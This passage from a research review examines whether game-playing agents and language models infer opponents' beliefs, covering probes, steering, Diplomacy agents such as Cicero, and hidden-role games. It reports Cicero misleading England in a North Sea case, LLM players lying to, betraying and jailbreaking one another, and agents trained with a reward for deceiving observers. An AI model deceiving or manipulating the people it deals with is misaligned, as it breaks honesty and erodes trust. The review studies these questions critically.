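| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network predicted parts of speech as accurately as the linear probe, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

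Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a result. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can distinguish words more easily using the first layer, and therefore memorize more easily. In a comparison between agents trained to compete and agents trained to cooperate, higher probe accuracy for one group might likewise only mean that its activations are easier to memorize from.

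If hiders tend to end up in the wood late in a game, a probe can gain accuracy just by detecting how late it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in the step-by-step reasoning of language models, where the outcome the probes had to predict was more common at early positions. The researchers trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. These control probes can learn only from position, so if the real probes score higher, the difference must come from something else.

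Control tasks depend on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which worked by prompting a language model, got 74.48% of random labels right. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments had suggested it was the most selective.

Sobotka and colleagues used another check, which penalizes a probe for needing many examples. It measures how much the probe can shorten a message listing opponents' types when the sender and receiver both have the language model's hidden states. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the rest of the message. For the best layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the message was 1.85 times as long without the probe as with it. Probes on early layers did not shorten the message, which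 suggests that the information about the opponent's type formed as the model processed the prompt.

### Changing the hidden state

These checks can't show whether the agent uses the information the probe decodes. Testing that requires an intervention, and researchers commonly change a hidden state *h* in one of three ways. Let *d* be a direction of length 1, such as the one along which a probe decodes the hider's route.

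- Removal deletes the part of *h* that lies along *d*, so that *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. If the seeker relies on that part, its play should change.
- Steering adds to the hidden state, so that *h*′ = *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Pushing the state toward "the hider is going to the wood" should send the seeker to the wood.
- Activation patching copies activations from one game into another. If they come from a game in which the hider went to the wood, the seeker should go there too.

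Removal and steering can both fail because the policy doesn't use the direction that the probe found. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state rise whenever the hider takes the route to the wood, and the probe uses one while the policy uses the other. Changing the probe's number has no effect, even though the probe is accurate and the seeker does use the hider's route. More generally, if the next layer computes a score *w* · *h* from the hidden state *h*, steering along *d* changes that score by *α*(*w* · *d*), which is zero whenever *w* and *d* are at right angles.

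An intervention can also change behavior by altering something other than the decoded information. Removing a direction also deletes any other information it carries. Strong steering can push the network into a state that never occurs in play, as could the blindfold test on the foraging agent. Patching uses states that do occur, but unless the researcher matches the two games closely, it also copies other differences between them, such as the seeker's own position. A drop in score, like that of the network that played matching pennies, is therefore weaker evidence than a switch to the specific action that fits the new belief.

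### Plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues provide this stronger kind of evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. But the agent had no explicit model of how its moves would change the board, and nobody knew whether it planned or followed complicated rules of thumb.

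The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. One linear probe used a square's 32 numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Including the eight surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but made little difference to the probes trained on the network, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square in that square's own numbers.

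The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network first represented a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues then altered the activations that represented the plans, and report that they could make the agent form and carry out plans they chose.

Sokoban has only one player, so the study demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about opponent modeling. It may also be an easier case, because a plan for the agent's own moves leads directly to its next action, while a belief about another player affects what the agent does only if it changes the agent's best response.

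### Two agents and three corridors

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tried a similar approach with two agents. The experiment was small and was published on a personal website without peer review. The agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and have to reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each knows only its own goal and loses reward if the two collide. The agents use a modified version of the network from the Sokoban study.

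A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted which corridor its partner would take. Cao scored the probe with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most cases of each corridor with few false alarms. F1 rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five. But there was no baseline probe trained on the raw input. On such a small grid, the partner may be close to its corridor after five steps, so its position alone could reveal its goal.

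Cao then took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the hidden state and added it to that state during a live episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions but had no lasting effect on its behavior. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as much. Cao's main explanation is that the policy uses information about the partner's goal that lies along other directions, probably spread over many parts of the network. Another possibility is that the agent had little use for the information. Its own goal was fixed, so information about its partner's goal could help it avoid a collision but could not change where it had to go.

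The two agents also shared one set of network weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. Because the same network chooses both agents' moves, it may predict the partner by reusing what it has learned about its own routes. Agents with separate networks could not do this so easily. The experiment is therefore an example of decodable information that the agents were not shown to use, but it can't show that agents in general ignore their partners' goals.

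Cao also tried the method on an existing agent for Overcooked, a cooking game. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. This agent's hidden state is a list of 64 numbers with no map of the kitchen, so it was impossible to tell whether the change had affected a belief about a particular dish or just disrupted the agent's play.

### Accurate beliefs and poor choices

Sobotka and colleagues tested use more thoroughly, with three language models whose weights are public: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers did not train the models on the games. Their study can therefore show whether the models use beliefs about opponents, but not whether competition taught them to form or use such beliefs. They chose three kinds of games:

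- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, and the opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model isn't told.
- A larger version of Kuhn's poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them know which word is the secret one. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the uninformed player, the chameleon, is.

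The researchers tried to decode five hidden facts from each model's activations just before it chose an action, and also asked the model about those facts directly. For four of them (the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity), they trained linear probes, which were more accurate than the model's answers. For the fifth, the secret word, they could not use an ordinary trained probe, so they measured how closely the hidden state matched the model's own representation of each word. The models' answers were more accurate than this measure.

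The comparison somewhat favored the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of games labeled with the correct answers, while the models answered without such training. This may explain part of the probes' advantage, even if the activations did contain the information.

To test whether the models used these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues steered the hidden states along the probes' directions and checked whether this brought a model's choices closer to the ones it made when the belief was true. In the matrix games it did so in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The results were close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon, which the probes had decoded poorly. The beliefs seem to have influenced the models' choices somewhat, but the tests can't distinguish a model that makes little use of its beliefs from one that uses them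 along other directions.

A further test avoids this problem because it doesn't change the activations at all. The researchers took the decoded probability *b* that the opponent would choose A and worked out which action *a* had the highest expected payoff,

*b* · *u*(*a*, A) + (1 − *b*) · *u*(*a*, B),

where *u* is the model's payoff. In about 95% of 1,000 matrix games, this action would have earned more on average than the model's own play. That figure includes tiny gains, since a model that picks the right action 99% of the time still earns slightly less than one that always picks it. The average gap was large, however. Llama covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and perfect play. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, which brings the total to

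34.4 + 0.962 × 65.6 ≈ 97.5%.

So Llama's activations contained nearly all the information it needed to play well, but it often played badly. Some of these mistakes, though, were not failures to use beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' example prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent chooses A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent chooses B. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and a more accurate belief about the opponent would not help it. Splitting the results by whether the best action depended on the opponent would show more clearly how well the models use their beliefs.

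Some of the errors had an even simpler cause, a bias toward the label A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when its label was A, but a much lower one when its label was B. The bias toward A remained even when the researchers listed B first.

Good choices also didn't require a decodable belief about the opponent's type. In one version of the matrix games, the two possible types differed in their payoffs, and the model had to infer how each would play. The type was harder to decode in this version than in the one where the prompt stated how often each type chose each action. Yet Llama chose the best response in 94% of the games, more often than in the easier version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions, which would be action prediction, the second rung of the seeker's ladder.

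The decoded beliefs got worse over long matches. Early on, they shifted after each action roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the actual shifts and the correct ones had fallen by more than half.

Stating the decoded beliefs in the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4, however, played hide-and-seek much better when told the hider's beliefs, so more capable models may be better at using such information. The researchers could not read GPT-5.4 mini's activations, so they asked it what it believed. Acting optimally on its answers would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

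### Letting the game continue

Steering a single decision doesn't show how the rest of the match would change. If an intervention makes an agent defect in round three of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the partner may retaliate in round four, and the agent must then respond. In a replay of a recorded match, the partner continues as if the agent had cooperated.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used both approaches. They had pairs of small language models play ten-round games, with or without exchanging one-sentence messages before each round. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending them carried no penalty and they were not binding. Across four models and four games, the messages reduced the rate at which players switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%.

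To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers took the average difference between hidden states after a message about mutual benefit and hidden states after a message about maximizing one's own score. This gave them a direction for each layer. They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma, first by adding it during single decisions from recorded matches. They then removed it at every choice of action in new matches, so that each altered choice became part of the history for later rounds. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The middle column gives the change in the log-odds of one action over the other, beyond the effect of a random direction.

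| Layer | Adding the direction to one decision | Removing it throughout a match: change in switching |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| 20 | 0.10 | +9.9 points |
| 22 | 0.21 | +64.0 points |
| 24 | 0.16 | +36.5 points |
| 26 | 0.13 | −3.4 points (not significant) |

A change of 0.21 in the log-odds turns an even choice into roughly 55 to 45. At the same layer, removing the direction throughout a match raised switching from 6% to 70%. At layer 26, the effect on a single decision was larger than at layer 20, but removal had no clear effect on the match. The size of the effect on one decision was therefore a poor predictor of the effect over ten rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the direction in the single-decision test and removed it in the match test.

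With the direction removed, Qwen's choices were not simply random, because it still chose with high confidence and alternated between the two actions, much as it did in matches without messages. But Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison in the full matches, so removing another direction might have had a similar effect. The two kinds of messages also favored different actions, so the direction may represent a preference for one action as much as information about the partner.

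Sobotka and colleagues measured how steering affected single decisions. The weak effects they found could have grown or disappeared over a whole match against an opponent that reacts.

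## How do Diplomacy systems model other players' intentions?

In the board game Diplomacy, the right move nearly always depends on what the other players are about to do. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise anything but don't have to keep their promises. All players then write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time.

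In Diplomacy, a unit can hold, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, including another player's. When equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither moves, so players make little progress without allies. Support has to match the ally's order exactly. If Austria's army in Serbia supports an Italian move from Greece to Bulgaria and the Italian unit goes elsewhere, Austria has wasted its order. Everyone can see where the units are, so the main hidden information is what the other players plan to do and what they have told each other.

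Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring rule then gives a player with *C* centers a share equal to *C*² divided by the sum of all seven players' squared center counts. A player with 10 centers facing six players with 4 each gets 100 / (100 + 6 × 16) ≈ 51%. The seven scores average 14.3% and always add up to 100%, so in that sense Diplomacy is a zero-sum game. But two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so the minimax guarantee does not apply.

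### Self-play without human data

The first neural-network agents played no-press Diplomacy, a version without conversation in which players can still communicate through their orders. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that some of these moves show intent to other players instead of serving a purely tactical purpose. It also includes professional players' accounts of facing two of the systems described below.

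Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, starting with two randomly initialized networks. One network proposes a short list of orders for each player, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations. The other estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA approximates an equilibrium among the listed options, using a method related to counterfactual regret minimization, and plays its part of that equilibrium. It also tries small changes to the listed orders and adds any that would do better.

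In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games with top human players, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. For the full game, the researchers tested agents by putting one copy of an agent among six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
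|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Two DORAs trained in the same way from different random starting points each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can settle into any of several incompatible equilibria, and that people play yet another. The SAD agents also did badly in Hanabi with partners from other training runs, although Hanabi is fully cooperative.

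DORA plans as though every player followed the equilibrium it has computed, so its own policy is also its model of the others. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how well that policy predicts people. Its most probable order for a unit matched the human player's order only 29.1% of the time. Another agent, trained first on human games and then through self-play, reached 37.8%. That second agent scored 36.3% in games against six SearchBots, so an agent can play very well against human-like opponents while predicting people poorly.

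### Staying close to human play

Imitation has the opposite weakness, because a network trained to copy people predicts their orders well but plays badly. Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player chooses the policy *π* that maximizes

*u*(*π*) − *λ* · D(*π* ‖ *τ*),

where *u*(*π*) is the player's expected score given what the others do, and *τ* is the imitation policy, also called the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ. The number *λ* sets the penalty for departing from human habits. With the other players' policies held fixed, the solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

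*τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from that action.

Suppose people in Russia's position support Turkey 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, and that attacking would raise Russia's expected score by one percentage point. With *λ* = 0.1, the formula predicts an attack with probability 22%, close to the 20% that imitation alone predicts. With *λ* = 0.01 the prediction is 40%, and with *λ* = 0.001 it is almost 100%. In tests on no-press Diplomacy, *λ* = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. Even *λ* = 0.001 beat ordinary equilibrium search on both accuracy and score.

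These predictions partly account for what a player wants, which is more than the second rung of the seeker's ladder requires. But piKL's designers assume that everyone wants a higher score, and the system doesn't infer players' goals.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this idea into DORA's training to make a new agent, Diplodocus. They replaced the single *λ* with a distribution in which each value represents a type of player. After the first turn of a game, Diplodocus treats every player as equally likely to have a *λ* of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. In the Russian example, averaging over the four types gives an attack a probability of about 66%. Diplodocus itself plays with *λ* = 0.0001, so it pursues its own score with very little attachment to human habits, but it models other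 players as having some.

The researchers tested two versions, trained with different mixes of types, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The table also shows scores from games among varied agents, most of them human-like. BRBot learned the best response to the imitation policy.

| Agent | What it learned to play against | Score among agents | Score among people |
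|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 13% |
| BRBot | Imitated human play | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Types from human-like to almost purely score-seeking | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Types that all stay closer to human play | 28% | 27% |

The scores among people have standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament alone doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. DORA's poor result is clearer, since it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and one wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". In one game, DORA repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

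DORA and Diplodocus trained in largely the same way on the same competitive game, and the main difference was that Diplodocus was anchored to human play. An agent that started from human data but then trained without an anchor scored only 15% among the other agents, and its play diverged from that of humans as training went on. So strong self-play did not produce a usable model of people, and it eroded the one this agent had learned from human data. DORA may still have predicted copies of itself very well.

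Diplodocus models every player with the same four equally weighted types, and does not work out during a game which type each player is. This may be why, according to one expert, Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, and often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. Another expert thought it cooperated very well in one game but picked self-defeating fights in others. Even with the anchor, Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid, according to *AI Finds A Way*. For example, it played Germany, traditionally an army power, as a naval power early on.

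### How Cicero uses conversation

Cicero, which Meta entered in online games in 2022, plays the full game, including the conversation between players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) trained its networks on records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included messages. During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats four steps as it sends and receives messages.

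1. It predicts everyone's orders. A network trained on human games estimates what people would do given the board and the conversation. Cicero uses this estimate as the anchor for piKL, which shifts the prediction toward orders that would benefit the player. For each player, Cicero uses only the conversation it has had with that player. If it is plotting with Germany against England, its prediction for England does not assume that England knows.
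2. It plans a response. Cicero picks the orders with the best expected score against those predictions, with a small bonus for orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversation.
3. It writes messages. A language model receives an *intent*, a set of orders for Cicero and for the recipient. Cicero's part is what it currently plans to do. The recipient's part is whichever of the recipient's plausible orders would be best for Cicero. If the intent has Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austrian support, the model might ask Austria for that support.
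4. It filters the messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and another check rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third filter estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's orders. If the choice makes enough difference to Cicero's expected score, it discards the worst three.

To learn the third step, the language model needed human messages labeled with the orders they proposed. The orders that players actually gave would have been misleading labels, because players lie and change their minds. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe giving each turn a lie score, based on how likely the next turn's conversation was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores, trained a network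 on the rest to predict orders from conversation, and used that network to label all the messages. Ideally, a lie about moving to Holland would get the label "move to Holland", so the language model learned to match words to the plan they express. When Cicero supplies its real plan, the resulting message is usually honest.

In one published example, England's reply changes Cicero's predictions. Cicero, playing France, has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for Cicero withdrawing its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, and withdraws. If England answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks. If England asks Cicero to vacate Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too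 vulnerable. Only the reply differs between these cases, so Cicero acts on what it infers from conversation, at least in examples that its designers chose.

### Results, and where the abilities came from

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who were not told that an AI was in their game. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

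They also tested simpler versions of the language model. Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version had written each one.

| Information given to the model | Fits the state of the game | Fits Cicero's plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
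| Conversation, game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Intents mainly helped Cicero write messages that fit its plan. But the experts rated messages, not whole games, so the comparison doesn't show how much Cicero's wins depended on conversation or on predicting intentions.

Competition also accounts for only some of Cicero's abilities.

| Ability | Source |
|---|---|
| Predicting orders from the board and conversation | Imitation of human games |
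| Writing messages | Internet text and human games |
| Limiting each prediction to a conversation that the player took part in | An algorithm that the designers wrote |
| Adjusting predictions for each player's interests | The designers' algorithm, with position values from self-play |
| Judging how good a position is for each player | Self-play anchored to human play |

The self-play games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Competitive training therefore taught Cicero how to value positions, and so when a betrayal would be to its advantage, but not how to read or write messages. Its handling of what England knows looks like a step toward belief tracking, the fourth rung of the ladder, but this was built in by the designers rather than learned through competition.

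Cicero also models intentions narrowly. For strategy, it uses conversation only as evidence about orders for the current turn, and it doesn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. It also doesn't explicitly estimate whether a message is a lie. If a player promises a move that would hurt their own position, piKL just predicts that move with lower probability.

### The dispute over deception

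Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI deception*, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England against any such invasion. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception.

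Cicero's design ties messages to plans, but its messages can still mislead in several ways. Cicero reconsiders its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version, so it can break a promise that matched its plan when it was made. The orders it discusses for later turns come from a model that imitates people, not from its own planning. The filter for harmful messages can also remove an honest warning of an attack, since that would help the victim. Some messages also contradict the plan, and the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them in a small test that Brown and colleagues report in the supplement.

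A change of plan alone doesn't easily explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it reassured England. The reassurance could still be an error that Cicero's message filter missed. To count as theory of mind, it would have to come from an estimate of what England would believe. The filter makes a related prediction about how each message will change the recipient's orders, and it rejects the messages that would help Cicero least. It could therefore favor a false message over a true one because the false one is more useful, without representing either as true or false. A game transcript can't show whether this happened.

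In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how well Cicero communicates. In about two dozen games with human players, Cicero consistently outplayed them but was limited in its ability to deceive and persuade. This does not contradict Park and colleagues, since Cicero could sometimes mislead people and still be worse at it than human players are. The results suggest that Cicero wins more through tactics than through what it says, which makes its 25.8% score weaker evidence that it understands other players.

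### Language models at the same table

More recent studies have general-purpose language models play the whole game, without a separate planning algorithm like Cicero's. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), negotiation did not reliably help the models. OpenAI's o1 did much worse with negotiation than without it, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. The study also measured how often messages mentioned other players' intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at about 0.47, but this score does not measure whether the model predicted those intentions correctly.

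*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that larger models play better. It treats the ability of even small models to finish a game as a sign that strategic reasoning emerges from ordinary language-model training, but finishing a game requires little more than legal orders. It also found that models betrayed their immediate neighbors more often than other players. The models may have understood that early allies become rivals, but neighbors are also the easiest players to attack. In the persuasion experiments, lies succeeded 11% of the time and jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions) 31%. The jailbreak rate measures a weakness in following instructions more than a failure to read another player's intentions.

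Both studies tested existing models without training them through competition at Diplomacy, and stronger models are now available. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that many studies of this kind emphasize final results more than the negotiations themselves.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested predictions about intentions more directly in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). Their method extracts the deal proposed in a message and uses a game-playing agent's estimates of position values to calculate what each side would gain from it. They compared it with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which either judged whether a message was deceptive or checked the sender's stated plan against predicted orders. Their method was more precise than the language model, which flagged many truthful messages as lies. A larger model might do better, but the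 result fits the rest of the work on Diplomacy, where it is easier to tell whether players will keep a promise after calculating whether they would benefit from keeping it.

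## Do hidden-role games teach agents to infer and conceal roles?

Hidden-role games mix competition and cooperation, as team sports do, but most players have to work out who is on their side as well as predict what others will do. An informed minority knows which players belong to which team and tries to pass for part of the uninformed majority, most of whom know only their own roles. In Diplomacy, by contrast, everybody knows who is playing each country.

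AI researchers have mostly used three of these games and variations on them:

- In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the werewolves secretly kill a villager each night. By day, the surviving players talk and then vote to remove a suspect.
- In five-player Avalon, two spies hide among three members of the Resistance. Players take turns proposing who should go on a mission, and everyone votes openly on each proposal. Those who go secretly choose whether the mission succeeds, and a single spy can sabotage it. Three successes win the game for the Resistance and three failures win it for the spies. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows who the spies are but has to hide this, because one of the spies can still steal the win at the end by naming Merlin.
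- In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while an impostor tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject.

An agent can win a hidden-role game without identifying the hidden players or deceiving the others. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without suspecting anybody, and an impostor can win by killing quickly or saying little. A win rate therefore doesn't measure how well an agent reads other players or misleads them.

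### What one vote reveals

Suppose Ann is an ordinary Resistance member in Avalon. Two of the other four players are spies, so there are six equally likely pairs. Dan proposes sending Ben and Cara on a mission, and Eve votes for it. Ann assumes that Resistance members approve half of all missions, because they don't know who the spies are. She assumes a spy approves 80% of missions that include a spy and 40% of those that don't. For simplicity, she ignores the other votes.

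By Bayes' rule, each pair's new probability is proportional to 1/6 times the chance that Eve would have approved if those two were the spies. The mission then fails with one act of sabotage. At least one spy must have been on it, so Dan and Eve can't be the pair. If spies always sabotage, Ben and Cara can't be the pair either, because there would have been two acts of sabotage.

| Possible spies | Chance that Eve approves | Probability after her vote | Probability after the mission |
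|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara | 0.5 | 14% | 0 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.5 | 14% | 19% |
| Cara and Dan | 0.5 | 14% | 19% |
| Ben and Eve | 0.8 | 23% | 31% |
| Cara and Eve | 0.8 | 23% | 31% |
| Dan and Eve | 0.4 | 11% | 0 |

The probability that Eve is a spy rises from 50% to 57% after her vote and to 62% after the mission. Her vote also lowers the probability that Dan is a spy from 50% to 40%, because if both were spies, they would have had less reason to send a mission without either of them. Ann would miss this if she tracked suspicion of each player separately, so she has to track probabilities for whole combinations of roles.

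Eve can avoid revealing her role by approving half of all missions, regardless of who is on them. Every entry in the second column would then be 0.5, so her vote would not change Ann's beliefs. But if Eve is a spy, she would also approve fewer missions that her side could sabotage. To weigh this trade-off deliberately, she needs to estimate what Ann would infer, which is the fifth rung of the seeker's ladder. An agent that learns by trial and error might just discover that voting like everyone else wins more games.

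### DeepRole

Ann's conclusions depend on the percentages she assumed. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built an Avalon program called DeepRole that gets these percentages from strategies it computes itself. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways of assigning roles to five players: ten pairs of spies, times three choices of Merlin, times two choices of the spy who can name Merlin. After a public history *h*, the probability of an assignment *ρ* is proportional to

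*b*(*ρ*) · *c*(*ρ*, *h*) · *π*₁(*h*, *ρ*) · … · *π*₅(*h*, *ρ*),

where *b*(*ρ*) is the starting probability, 1/60, and *π*ᵢ(*h*, *ρ*) is the chance that player *i* would have acted as *h* requires if the roles were *ρ*. The term *c* is 0 if the assignment contradicts the history and 1 otherwise.

DeepRole needs *c* because it calculates each player's chance separately. If Ben and Cara are both in the Resistance, both must have chosen success and the mission could not have failed, but their separate chances don't reflect this. The deduction step removes such role assignments, as Ann did with Dan and Eve.

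DeepRole computes its strategies with counterfactual regret minimization, using neural networks to estimate the outcome of later stages. This method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players, but it worked well in simulations. Removing the deduction step from a simplified version of DeepRole made it weaker.

DeepRole then played with people on an Avalon website. The table shows how often a fifth player's team won, depending on who that player was and who filled the other four seats.

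| Fifth player | With four DeepRoles | With four humans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Human | 38.8% | 48.1% |

The 60.0% comes from only 80 games and has a standard error of 5.5 points. DeepRole did better than the average human both as a spy and in the Resistance, but there were too few games for either result to be reliable on its own. The humans also knew which players were DeepRole. DeepRole beat the human average without reading or writing chat messages. A human playing with four DeepRoles had nobody to chat with, which may partly explain the 38.8%.

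Serrino and colleagues also tracked DeepRole's beliefs, which measures identification separately from winning. When it played for the Resistance and three missions succeeded, the probability it assigned to the true pair of spies rose quickly. In games with three failed missions, it often had not identified them. Its beliefs also improved during games it only watched. However, DeepRole's success doesn't show that competition teaches an agent to infer roles, because its designers wrote the inference procedure, as in ReBeL and BAD. Self-play supplied the strategies that DeepRole uses to interpret actions.

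### Learning to find the impostor

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) left more for the agents to learn. Four crewmates collect fuel while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The crewmates win by depositing enough fuel or by voting the impostor out. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left. Players cannot chat, but during each 25-step vote they can see each other's choices and change their own.

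Agents earned 4 points for a win and lost 4 for a defeat, with small extra rewards for collecting fuel and for freezing a crewmate. In all ten training runs with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the impostor ended up winning mostly by freezing crewmates.

The researchers then trained each agent's network to predict the impostor's identity from its hidden state, and let the critic, which is used only during training, see everyone's role. Five of ten runs still ended with the impostor winning by freezing. In three, the crewmates won by voting. In the other two, they won mainly by collecting fuel, and they moved around in pairs whose members tended to vote alike.

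Rewards for winning and for small steps toward it were therefore not enough for these crewmates. Kopparapu and colleagues explain that once one side wins efficiently, the other gets too little feedback to find a counter-strategy. In the runs that crewmates came to win, their predictions of the impostor improved early in training, although surviving longer may also have given them more evidence. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which mattered. The same agent also played the impostor in every game of a run, so the crewmates could have learned that agent's habits rather than how to detect impostors in general.

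### A reward for misleading others

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, studied how agents conceal their roles. In the main scenario of their game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find and kill the general. A green soldier harvests wood and has no stake in the fight. Only the red soldier can see which team each soldier is on. The soldiers can't talk, so they reveal their roles only by moving and shooting.

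In half of the training runs, red also earned a bonus for misleading the others. A separate network estimated how an observer would interpret each of red's actions. Let *ρ* now be the probability the observer assigns to the action if the soldier is red, divided by the probability it assigns if the soldier's role is unknown. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the observer's belief that the soldier is red by *ρ*. The bonus is −log *ρ*.

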